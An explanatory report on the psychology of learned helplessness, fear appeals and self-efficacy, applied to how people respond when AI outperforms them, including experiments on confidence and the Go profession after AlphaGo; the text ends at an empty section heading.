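# Psychological effects of perceived AI superiority and of warnings about AI catastrophe

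## What do helplessness and hopelessness mean, and how could AI cause them?

Learned helplessness is passivity that follows the experience of outcomes one's own actions could not change. Hopelessness is the expectation that bad outcomes will come and that nothing one does can change them. The idea of learned helplessness came from laboratory experiments on animals in the 1960s, and psychologists soon used it as a model of human depression. Both terms now appear in discussions of AI because people hear that it outperforms them, that nobody can stop its advance, and that it may kill everyone.

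A person can hear all of that and worry without becoming helpless, or become passive about AI without worrying much. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which beliefs make people stop trying. Psychologists have studied this for almost sixty years, and the founders of the field have revised their theory twice.

### The dogs that could not stop the shock

Two graduate students in Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, made the finding by accident. They had given dogs 64 pairings of a tone with a shock to the feet. When they later put the same dogs in a box where jumping a barrier would end a shock, most never learned to jump, as Baratta, Seligman and Maier recount in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023). Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*,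 left out the tone and found the same failure. They also ruled out two possible explanations. The dogs still failed when the test shocks were stronger, so they had not simply got used to being shocked. Dogs paralysed with curare during the first shocks also failed later, so the cause was not a movement learned during those shocks that interfered with jumping.

That left the possibility that the dogs had learned something about control. Seligman and Maier tested this in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967) by splitting 24 dogs into three groups of eight. The escape group received 64 shocks while hanging in a harness, and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. A second, "yoked" group received 64 shocks in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average on that trial, for a total of 226 seconds of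 shock. The third group got no shocks in the harness.

A day later, the yoked and escape dogs took a test in a box with two compartments. The untreated dogs took the same test. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Any dog could end the shock by jumping to the other side.

| Group | Could the dogs end the first shocks? | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 of the 10 trials | Average failures out of 10 |
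|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Yes | 0 of 8 | 2.63 |
| Yoked | No | 6 of 8 | 7.25 |
| No shock in the harness | (none given) | 1 of 8 | 2.25 |

The escape and yoked dogs had been through the same amount of shock, and the escape dogs did about as well as dogs with no earlier shock at all. Pain alone therefore could not explain the passivity. The groups differed in control, which has an exact meaning here. An outcome is beyond an animal's control when, for everything the animal might do,

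P(outcome | action) = P(outcome | no action).

Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that the shock was equally likely to end whether or not they responded, expected the same in the new box, and so had no incentive to try. This learning also seemed to make it harder for them to learn that a response had worked. Occasionally a yoked dog jumped and ended the shock, but on the next trial it went back to sitting through it.

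In a second experiment, some dogs first practised escaping shock in the box, then received inescapable shock in the harness, then returned to the box, where they escaped normally. Seligman and Maier later called this protection immunization. In the harness, these dogs also pressed the useless panels more than dogs without the earlier practice did.

People behave in a similar way, at least in the laboratory. Hiroto (1974) divided college students into three groups. One group could stop a loud noise by pressing a button four times, one could not stop it, and one heard no noise. In the next task, everyone could stop the noise by sliding a lever from one side to the other, but the typical student from the group that had been unable to stop it just sat and listened. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect also carried over between different kinds of task. Inescapable noise left students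 worse at solving anagrams, and insoluble puzzles left them worse at escaping noise.

### Why people explain their failures, and what follows

The simple theory did not adequately explain why people in these experiments reacted so differently from one another. In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) argued that a person who finds that nothing works asks why, and that the answer determines how far the harmful effects extend. They classified the causes people give as internal or external, stable or unstable, and global or specific.

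Suppose a student works all week on an essay and then watches an AI system produce a better one in a minute. The student might explain this in any of eight ways.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and global | "I'm not clever enough." | "AI will beat people at any kind of thinking." |
| Stable and specific | "I've never been able to write essays." | "AI beats people at essays." |
| Unstable and global | "I'm worn out, and all my work is suffering." | "Every course is a mess until teachers adjust to AI." |
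| Unstable and specific | "I rushed this one." | "This question happened to suit a machine." |

According to the 1978 theory, a student who blames failure on a stable cause will still be discouraged next term, and one who blames it on a global cause will be discouraged in other subjects too. Blaming an internal cause lowers self-esteem. The most harmful explanation is therefore one that is internal, stable and global.

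Abramson and colleagues distinguished internal from external causes by comparing a person with "relevant others", and AI makes that comparison harder to apply. A failing mathematics student takes no comfort from random strangers' inability to do topology, because the relevant comparison is with other mathematics students. For the same reason, a schoolchild does not lose self-esteem over problems that only professional mathematicians can solve. Whether a student sees an AI's better performance as a personal failure therefore depends largely on whether the student regards the AI as a rival in the same class or as something more like a calculator. The 1978 theory does not cover this case, since its "others" were all people.

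Abramson and colleagues called it personal helplessness when a person believes that others could succeed where they cannot, and universal helplessness when a person believes that nobody could. Universal helplessness doesn't lower self-esteem, but it still reduces motivation, because someone who thinks effort is useless has no reason to try, even if everyone else is in the same position. Telling a student that AI outperforms everybody may therefore protect their pride without making them more willing to work on the next essay.

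A person can be outperformed by AI without losing control. A student who writes worse essays than an AI can still learn and improve with practice. The student becomes helpless only if what they want, such as writing the best essay in the room or getting a writing job, no longer depends on what they do.

Abramson and colleagues acknowledged in 1978 that the evidence for the three dimensions was thin, because most of their explanations of earlier results came after the fact. They cite an experiment by Tennen and Eller that gave people insoluble problems labeled as getting easier or harder. People who failed the "easy" problems did worse on later anagrams, while those who failed the "hard" ones did better. The results of *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman, 1976) are harder to interpret. Depressed students improved strikingly when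 they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. But Abramson and colleagues point out that students who were not depressed did badly after insoluble problems whichever cause they blamed.

The 1978 paper also distinguished sadness from helplessness. Someone who receives $1,000 a month from a trust fund has no control over the money and may well become passive about it, but does not get depressed. According to the paper, people feel low only if they expect something bad to happen or expect to lose something precious. This report uses "hopelessness" to mean expecting a bad outcome and expecting to have no control over it.

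### Passivity as the starting point

Half a century after the dog experiments, Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory that passivity is learned. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn that they have control.

The evidence comes from studies of rats' brains. In the newer version of the experiment, one rat can end a shock to its tail by turning a wheel. A second rat gets identical shocks but its wheel does nothing, and a third gets no shocks. Prolonged shock excites serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and those cells suppress escape and heighten fear. When a rat learns that turning the wheel stops the shock, part of its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, inhibits these cells.

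Baratta and colleagues describe two experiments that give evidence that this is more than a correlation. In the first, researchers silenced the prefrontal region in rats that had a working wheel. The rats learned to turn the wheel as fast as other rats, but later behaved as if they had never had control. In the second, researchers activated the region in rats that had no control, and those rats later escaped well. The new account also explains why helplessness in animals usually fades in two or three days. Something learned would normally last longer, but a temporary change in the sensitivity of serotonin cells would last about that long.

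The reversal suggests that correcting a false belief may not be enough to cure helplessness. If passivity is an animal's starting state, removing a discouraging belief only returns the animal to that state, and it still needs the experience of making something happen. Older findings fit this view. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, cured helpless dogs by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock. Teasdale, in work that Abramson and colleagues describe, found that remembering past successes changed how people explained a failure as much as a real success did, but only the real success restored their performance. Finishing a piece of work that visibly improves through effort should therefore help the student with the essay more than a talk about human uniqueness would.

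Having control over one stressor also protects against later ones. Rats that could control a shock in adolescence were protected from the effects of uncontrollable shock 56 days later. Activating the prefrontal region without a shock gave no protection, so both adversity and control were required.

These findings call for caution, partly because most of the work used male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel just as well, but this did not protect them, apparently because they used brain circuits for habit. A drug that blocked one dopamine receptor restored the protection. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that the new evidence does not rule out learned helplessness. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* (2021) links the expectation of control to the same general brain region in healthy adults, which is encouraging but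 far from a treatment. Baratta and colleagues call their extension of the rat findings to psychotherapy speculative.

### Beliefs about what one can do

Helplessness theory is closely related to research on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a given task. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whom Abramson and colleagues quote at length, pointed out that people give up for two different reasons. Some doubt that they can do what is required, which corresponds to personal helplessness. Others are sure of their ability but expect it to make no difference because their environment is unresponsive, which corresponds to universal helplessness. The first group needs skills and confidence, but more confidence will not help the second group, who need their environment to change.

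Many outcomes that matter for AI are beyond any one person's control. For those, the relevant belief is collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can bring about a result. Someone with collective efficacy may be certain that their own letter to a legislator will change nothing and still think that a large enough movement could get a law passed.

Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome, and it is distinct from self-efficacy. A programmer who approves code that an AI wrote may be able to write it unaided, and may get the program they wanted, without feeling that they made it. Their sense of agency has then dropped while their self-efficacy is intact, so a questionnaire about confidence would not detect the change.

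### What fear does

Helplessness research began by studying the effects of events on animals, whereas warnings about AI are messages. Communication researchers call a message a fear appeal when it tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. They had long known that fear appeals sometimes work and sometimes backfire, but their theories could explain only the successes. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both.

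In the model, a person who sees a warning first judges the threat, both how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, the person ignores the message and the process stops. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, describes this step. If the threat seems serious, the person feels fear and then judges efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one could carry it out.

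People who see a serious threat and an effective response focus on the danger. They look for information, form intentions and act, which Witte called danger control. People who see a serious threat but no effective response try to manage their fear instead, which is called fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists its usual forms as avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the danger. The greater the perceived threat, the stronger either reaction. In tests of the model, strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses.

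Fear control is different from helplessness, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who dismisses extinction warnings as marketing may be cheerful and active in the rest of life, and would count as unworried in a survey.

The model also needs some adjustment to fit AI. Witte developed the theory around health messages, in which the frightened person can usually do something, such as get a vaccine or wear a seat belt. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from human extinction. Any response would mostly have to come from governments, companies or large movements, so the efficacy that matters is largely collective. Witte's diagram of the model in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) does not include collective efficacy.

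### Three messages that people run together

The claims "AI is better than you", "AI cannot be stopped" and "AI may kill everyone" often appear in the same article, but each relates to a different belief.

People judge their abilities partly by comparison, so being told that AI is better than them may lower their confidence and self-esteem, especially if they see AI as a relevant comparison. This may happen even though the claim, taken literally, shouldn't change their self-efficacy, which is their belief that they can do a task. A student who could write a decent essay on Monday can still write one after seeing an AI's version on Tuesday. The claim can also lower the reward people expect from effort if their goal was to be the best.

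The claim that AI cannot be stopped undermines the belief that action would work, whether by one person (response efficacy) or by many (collective efficacy). Because the claim doesn't reflect on anyone's abilities, a person who fully accepts it is universally helpless about the course of AI without losing self-esteem. An example of this helplessness is what Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff call AI resignation, the sense that AI has closed off one's power to shape the future.

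The claim that AI may kill everyone maximizes the perceived severity of the threat. It also raises perceived susceptibility, because "everyone" includes the listener. But it includes nothing about whether the threat can be controlled. A person who thinks that AI may cause extinction, and that governments could prevent this, has the combination of beliefs that the extended parallel process model associates with action.

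The combination of beliefs matters more than any one of them. Someone who believes that AI is unstoppable and will make everybody rich is like the trust-fund recipient, passive but content. Someone who believes that it is unstoppable and will kill everybody has both parts of hopelessness, since they expect a terrible outcome and expect to be unable to prevent it. Even then, low mood may not follow. Abramson and colleagues noted that they would have liked a million dollars each from their journal's editor and had no way of getting it, yet were not sad. They suggested that people grieve over what is on their minds. Many people who would give a gloomy answer about AI in a poll may rarely think about it.

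### Whether words are enough

In the strict sense, learned helplessness requires experience of uncontrollable outcomes, such as the 64 shocks that the dogs could not stop. A person who reads that AI will take over has had no such experience. Whether reading alone can produce the same passivity is an empirical question, and the theories make different predictions about it.

According to the 1978 account, expecting to have no control is enough to reduce motivation, even if the expectation is false. A message convincing enough to create that expectation should therefore cause passivity. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025) also emphasizes the perceived lack of control, which can persist when control is possible. The 2016 account suggests that a message alone would not be enough, at least for the brainstem mechanism, which is triggered by prolonged exposure to something aversive.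 Reading a headline is not prolonged exposure. Months of dread might be, but experiments on tail shocks can't show whether dread has the same effect.

In two human experiments, what the experimenter said about a task changed how people behaved afterwards. Hiroto told some students that the noise task was a matter of skill and others that it was a matter of chance, and those told it was chance were more helpless. Roth and Kubal, whose study Abramson and colleagues discuss, had people fail a task and then take part in what looked like an unrelated experiment. Those who had been told that the first task predicted college grades did worse on the second than those told it was only an experiment in learning. But people in both studies also had a task in front of them, and Roth and Kubal's had just failed one, so what they were told was only part of their experience.

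Learned helplessness also seems to depend on having tried to change the situation. When experimenters played inescapable noise to people and told them to listen without doing anything about it, they did not become helpless. Most people are in roughly that position with AI, because they hear about it but have never tried to change its course. On this evidence, they should be less prone to learned helplessness than someone who has campaigned for years and lost, or an illustrator who has applied for forty jobs without success.

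A proper test would give some people the message about AI and others a neutral text, then give everyone a problem they could solve or a chance to act that might work, and compare how many in each group try. Asking people how worried they are about AI doesn't measure whether they would try.

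## What happens to people's confidence when an AI outperforms them?

People who lose a game to an AI become less confident at that game, but they don't necessarily stop trying, and some try harder. Looking at an AI's work can even raise people's confidence if they think AI is worse at the job than people are. These results look contradictory partly because researchers have put people in different situations. Some participants believed they had just lost to an AI. Others read a joke or slogan they thought an AI had written, or did their own work with an AI available.

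### Losing a puzzle game

The most direct test is an academic experiment that the consulting firm OwnYourAI summarizes in *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*. Participants played a visual reasoning game against what they believed was an AI. The researchers chose whether to show each player a win or a loss, regardless of performance, and made up the solving times. Players then filled in questionnaires.

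| Average score | Players who "won" | Players who "lost" | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Self-efficacy at the task | 3.63 | 3.30 | Yes (p = .008) |
| General self-efficacy | 3.73 | 3.80 | No (p = .531) |
| AI anxiety | 2.34 | 2.40 | No (p = .706) |

The gap in sense of agency was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards. Losers doubted their ability at the game but not their ability in general. The 1978 theory of helplessness would predict this if they blamed the loss on something specific to the game. *Am I Still Creative?* similarly distinguishes confidence in a particular creative task, which changes easily, from a more settled view of oneself as a creative person. One lost game is unlikely to change a person's settled view of their general ability.

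Players who lost were on average about as anxious about AI as players who won. Players who felt less in control and less able did tend to report more anxiety, and the researchers concluded that losing raises anxiety indirectly, through those beliefs. Given the similar averages, any such effect was either tiny or offset by something else. The players also answered all the questions after the game, so it is just as possible that anxious people judged themselves more harshly.

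The experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to the opponent being an AI. It had no group that lost to a person, and losing to a person probably lowers confidence too. It also compared losers with winners, not with people who had played alone, so winning may have caused part of the gap by raising confidence. OwnYourAI, which sells AI consulting, gives no sample size.

The losers' low sense of agency is also hard to call damage, because nothing any player did affected the result and it was the winners who overestimated their control. Questionnaires also capture only part of the sense of agency. Researchers can measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which people tend to judge as shorter when they caused the result themselves. *Working with an online artificial partner* (2025) reports that a virtual partner lowered people's stated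 sense of agency but raised the indirect measure. According to PsyPost, this happened even though participants knew the partner was just code.

### Losing, then working faster

The puzzle game ended when the player lost, but the psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand (2020) let losing participants play another round. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes their experiments, each with about 75 college students. The students worked through Raven's matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns with a missing piece, and believed they were competing against an "artificial agent". The agent was really a recorded video of a blob pulsating in the corner of the screen.

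After 24 problems, the researchers told one group that the agent had scored better than they had, another that it had scored worse, and a third nothing. In the next round, the students who thought they were losing reached the right answers faster than the other two groups, though they didn't get more answers right. Spatola and Normand compare this to losing to the computer in a video game, which gives the player a standard to beat without putting their social standing at risk.

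The improvement did not extend to students who felt threatened by the agent. Those students were also more likely to think that such systems could improve, and so to expect a worse defeat next time. The experiment did not assign students to feel threatened, so the feeling may have caused that expectation, the expectation may have caused the feeling, or something else about the students may have caused both. With three groups of about 25, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so the speed-up needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

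The two experiments are compatible because one measured people's beliefs about themselves and the other measured their performance. A student can feel outclassed and work faster as a result. *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement* describes two views in research on AI at work. The traditional view is that a threat from AI undermines confidence, while the "challenge stressor" view is that a moderate threat makes people assess their abilities and work on improving them, which strengthens their belief that they can cope.

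### Feeling more confident next to an AI

A much larger set of experiments found that AI raised people's confidence. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, ran seven main experiments and four supplementary ones with 6,801 participants in total. In each comparison, everyone saw the same piece of work, but half believed an AI had made it and half believed another survey participant had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have made something better.

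| Work that participants saw | Confidence if they thought an AI made it | Confidence if they thought a person made it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about an antidepressant | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing of a hand | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem (by Robert Frost) | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story about rain | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
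| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 | About 0 |

The extra confidence made people more willing to try the task themselves. After reading the story about rain, 23.5% of participants who thought an AI had written it agreed to write one of their own, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. In the caption experiment, people who had seen a supposedly AI-written caption rated their own attempts as funnier, but three judges who didn't know which group each caption came from saw no difference.

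Reich and Teeny explain the results by social comparison, the habit of judging one's own ability against other people's. Participants thought AI was worse than a human peer at jokes, drawing, poems and stories, so comparing themselves with it was flattering. They thought AI and people were about equally good at writing factual paragraphs, and the effect disappeared for that task. Because participants did not believe AI had outperformed them, the experiments are evidence about how feeling superior to AI affects people, and about the comparison that produces that feeling.

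### If people start to rank AI above themselves

If people gain confidence when they rank AI below a human peer, and ranking it level has no effect, they should lose confidence when they rank it higher. Reich and Teeny came close to testing this in two supplementary experiments with 800 people each. They varied whether a human or AI creator was described as having a lot of emotional depth or authenticity. People who read about a deeper or more authentic creator became less confident in their own creative ability, and the effect was as large for AI as for humans. So people do revise their view of AI's creativity, and their confidence in their own changes with it. But people who read about a supposed AI creator were still more confident overall than those who read about a supposed human. The prediction that people lose confidence when they rank AI above a human peer is therefore an extrapolation,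 though a natural one.

The quality of the work also affects confidence. In another experiment, 802 people saw a cartoon of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat, with either a weak caption ("Back up, cat") or a good one about the cat's nine lives and the mouse's six bullets. Average confidence was 4.11 after the weak caption and 2.71 after the good one. That difference, 0.85 standard deviations, was more than three times the effect of believing that an AI had written the caption. Better AI jokes would therefore lower people's confidence even if they still thought machines couldn't be funny.

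Reich and Teeny collected these data between June 2024 and February 2025, and the rankings behind them may not last. Confidence may not simply keep falling, because people compare themselves with those they see as moderately like them. Reich and Teeny argue that this includes AI because people perceive it as "semihuman". People may stop comparing themselves with an AI that is far better than everyone, or that they think of as a different kind of thing. If so, confidence would suffer most when AI is somewhat better than a person and still seems comparable. No experiment here has followed the same people through that change.

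### Whether the work still seems worth doing

Confidence is only part of what makes people try. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes a 2026 working paper by Nikolova and colleagues, who ran the same experiment on national samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. The task was to help with a campaign to get people to drink more water. Participants rated how meaningful the task was, looked at three slogans, and rated the task again. Half believed a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half believed AI marketing software had. At the end, participants could choose to suggest a slogan.

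The group that credited AI found the task less meaningful than the group that credited a professional did, by 0.07 standard deviations, and was 3.4 percentage points less likely to suggest a slogan. About 26% of all participants suggested one, so the difference is roughly an eighth of the overall rate.

This is the opposite of the result for the story about rain, where believing in an AI author made people more willing to write. Chance may have played a part in either result, since a rough calculation from the sample sizes puts each difference about 2.3 standard errors from zero, not far past the usual threshold for significance. But if both differences are real, confidence can't be the whole explanation, because participants judged the supposedly AI-written slogans to be *less* creative and persuasive, which by Reich and Teeny's reasoning should have made them feel more able to compete.

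The purpose of the task may explain the difference. Participants wrote a story for its own sake, but a slogan was for a campaign, and someone who thinks software is already producing slogans may see little point in adding another. Brookings favours a similar explanation, that AI takes away some of the work's meaning. However, the measured loss of meaning was very small, and it would need to have reduced effort disproportionately to explain why participants wrote an eighth fewer slogans.

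According to situated expectancy-value theory, which comes from educational psychology, people's motivation depends on both whether they expect to succeed at a task and how much they value it. They may value it because they enjoy it, because it is useful, or because doing it well matters to their sense of who they are. They weigh this value against the task's drawbacks, including the loss of time they could spend on other things. An AI can raise a person's expectation of success while making the task seem less useful and the time it takes harder to justify.

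Tran, Harper and Price (2026), in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, used this theory to interview 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course. AI could do most of the assignments, and ten of the students had used outside tools such as ChatGPT for their programming work. Students questioned whether programming was worth the hours it took and whether the skill would be useful later. They got less satisfaction from a program when AI had spared them the struggle, and some of their confidence depended on having AI available.

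Nearly all the students said they preferred to learn through effort, but nearly all felt tempted to use AI as a shortcut. Some coped by setting themselves rules about when to use it, or by reminding themselves that the point was to learn. Others used it in ways that went against their own values. Very little of this resembles giving up. A student who believes that effort works but still skips it is struggling with temptation, which reassurance about their ability wouldn't solve.

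Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these reactions are. The interviewer may also have encouraged the reactions by playing a one-minute video of AI writing code before asking about motivation. Tran and colleagues deliberately chose future engineers for whom programming was a means to an end, and they warn against assuming that computer science students feel the same.

INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of a training programme in which some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while the system controlled the help for others. Students with help on demand completed 24% fewer training games. Many said that clicking the help button reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. Yet they went from clicking it about five times per game in the first week to more than twice that by week 12.

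### What decides whether confidence rises or falls

People's confidence seems to depend a great deal on whether they see the AI as a rival or a tool. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of people who had made chatbots part of everyday life, the most common experience was a stronger sense of agency. Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, said that AI had improved her communication at work and sped up her career, which gave her more freedom and more choices. The AI could presumably write better work messages than she could, and she benefited from that because she was using it to get something she wanted, not competing with it. However, people who have bad experiences with chatbots are less likely to become regular users, so we can't conclude much about everyone else from such accounts.

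*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference poster, reports experimental evidence from ten studies that people who saw relations between humans and AI as zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) felt that AI threatened human identity. They defended themselves by denying that AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. The reaction was stronger when AI was superior and on tasks that humans and AI share. It was weaker for dangerous tasks, which people may be glad to hand over.

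Advertisers sometimes invite this reaction. The startup Artisan AI promoted its "AI worker" with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". According to the American Marketing Association, claims that AI is better than humans can lead consumers to see AI as a threat to humanity and boycott the brand, especially if they are already anxious about AI. Denial and boycotts are active responses that protect a person's self-regard.

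Relying passively on AI can lower people's confidence in their own ability. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports on an experiment in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks alone, in active collaboration with AI, or by passively relying on it. Compared with working alone, passive use reduced people's feeling of owning the work by 20%, and reduced both the meaning they found in it and their self-efficacy by 10%. Penn State describes self-efficacy here as confidence in doing the task without AI. Yet passive users enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result.

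*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 participants, also found that using AI reduced people's sense of meaning and ownership, but less so for those who were happy in their jobs. AI help may build some students' confidence. *Artificial intelligence in higher education and graduate employability*, a review, cites a study of 200 science and engineering undergraduates in which AI writing support was associated with higher motivation and self-efficacy, especially among weaker students. That study was only quasi-experimental, and the review points out that confident students may use AI more and that correlational studies can't show which came first.

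The effect should also depend on how important the task is to a person's identity. An AI that writes good essays should threaten someone who thinks of herself as a writer more than someone who writes only for school. The theory behind the student interviews treats identity as a separate source of value, and Wang's results concern human identity in general. But none of these experiments compared people who see a task as central to who they are with people who don't. Most used puzzles, captions and slogans that participants had little reason to care about, so they may underestimate the effect on people who do care about the task.

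People's reactions may also depend on whether they think they can close the gap. Spatola and Normand's students could reasonably hope to catch up with the blob in the next round, and the ones who felt threatened were those who expected it to pull further ahead. This fits the idea that a rival motivates people only if they think they can beat it, but a convincing test would have to vary both the size of the gap and whether people were trying to improve or to beat the AI.

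### Whether the effect spreads to other tasks

In the classic noise experiments, helplessness carried over to new tasks. None of the AI experiments described here had people lose to an AI and then try a different, solvable task, so none shows this kind of helplessness.

A few studies offer indirect evidence on whether being outperformed by an AI makes people try less at other tasks. Losing the puzzle game did not change people's general self-efficacy, which counts against a wide effect, although self-efficacy is a belief and not a measure of persistence. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports on research in which workers who had used generative AI for one task had much less desire to do another task without it. But those workers had just succeeded with AI's help, and boredom or the loss of a convenience could explain their reluctance without any belief that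 effort was useless. Tran and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which students who lost access to AI did worse than students who had never had it, unless the tool was designed to support their learning. Missed practice would explain that just as well as a belief that effort was useless.

A single defeat is also unlikely to make anyone helpless, since a person who loses a puzzle game can still solve the puzzles. Helplessness would probably take many defeats, which short experiments can't provide. Participants spent one to three minutes on each of Reich and Teeny's studies, and Reich and Teeny say the most important open question is how long the effect lasts. Outside the laboratory, some people have lost to AI for years at something they had spent their lives mastering. They include professional Go players and, more recently, mathematicians.

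## What happens to a profession when AI overtakes its best members?

The best-documented case is the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee later retired and gave AI as a reason, while the professionals who kept playing improved, at least in the opening. Mathematicians had a similar shock in 2026, and many younger ones say it has badly discouraged them.

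### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee turned professional at 12 and won 18 international titles. He expected to beat AlphaGo in a landslide. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best human player, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). In a Yonhap report published by The Korea Times (2021), he said he felt helpless against AI programs. This is close to what the 1978 theory calls universal helplessness, because Lee wanted to be at the top and neither he nor any other human could get there by trying harder.

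AI was not Lee's only reason for retiring. He did not deny that a conflict with the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) over membership fees had influenced him, according to a Yonhap report quoted in TNW's *World champion Go player retires* (2019), and he was suing to get his fees back. He had also announced his retirement in 2009, during a dispute with the association over its cut of international prize money, according to Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2009* (2009). Computers were no threat to top professionals then. Lee also kept playing for more than three years after he lost to AlphaGo, so it is hard to say how much of his decision was due to AI.

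Lee Se-dol has since spoken mostly about meaning. He told the New York Times in 2024 that losing had felt like his "entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy the game (The Star, *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). In his memoir, he calls Go since AlphaGo "a game with a predetermined answer" and asks what a professional is for in such a game (described in The Blue Roof, *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*). He told MIT Technology Review that he learned Go as an art, and he doesn't think copying moves from an answer key is art (quoted on a chess forum by towforce, *Article*, 2026).

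Lee has stayed active in other parts of his life. He has written several books, designed board games, lectured about AI and founded a Go academy for children with about a dozen branches. In 2026 he also sounded warmer about AI. In March he spoke of moving from competition to "an era of collaboration", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, and Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he called the AlphaGo match a stroke of luck that changed his life. But he made the first remark at an AI start-up's event and the second at an event with DeepMind's chief executive, where guests tend to be polite about AI. In July he warned at a business forum that AI would widen social gaps, according to Jo's *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (2026).

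### The professionals who kept playing

One champion's retirement is weak evidence of how the profession responded, but Go players record their games move by move, so researchers can check how everyone else did. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes a study in which Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the AI's choice. They simulated 10,000 continuations for each human decision.

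The quality of human decisions in Go stayed about level for 66 years and began to improve after 2016–17. Players also started to make novel moves, ones not previously recorded, earlier in the game. On average, these moves contributed less to the quality of play than familiar moves did before AlphaGo, and more afterwards.

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professional Go players before and after February 2017, when a strong AI program called Leela became publicly available. Before then, the average professional move left the player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the AI's best move would have. The gap then shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also made between 0.15 and 0.5 fewer serious errors per game (moves that cut their chance of winning by 10 points or more), and their worst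 mistake in a game reduced that chance by 4 to 7 points less than before.

Younger professionals improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues had expected this because of earlier research on age and technology, which suggests that younger people are more willing to take a risk on a new tool, rely less on old habits and find it easier to learn from something unfamiliar.

These results are evidence against widespread helplessness among the players who stayed, because people who think effort is useless don't usually study a machine's moves until they make fewer mistakes. The results don't cover players who left, since someone who quits in despair plays no more games to analyse. Neither team measured how the players felt. Lee's older brother, another professional who still competes and trains with AI, told the New York Times that players were studying the algorithms to try to close the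 gap but were "a long way away".

Players may also have learned less than their improved play suggests. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, an essay by a Go teacher, argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, where players can repeat AI moves from memory, and that play in the decisive middle of the game is no better than before. Choi and colleagues also found the largest gains early in the game. Shin and colleagues checked for memorization and concluded that it could not fully explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the novel moves. Even if the teacher is right, memorizing openings takes work, so the objection weakens claims about skill more than claims about motivation.

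Good evidence supports Lee's complaint about the answer key. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied standard corner openings, defined as the first eight moves in a corner, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For 15 years the four most popular openings made up 8–13% of the total, but after 2017 their share rose to as much as 37%. The best players changed most. The ten most popular openings of 2021 made up 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals that year, up from 4% in 2003. Players also spent less time on these openings and more on the later part of the game, where preparation with AI helps less and they still have to think for themselves.

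### When players let the AI play for them

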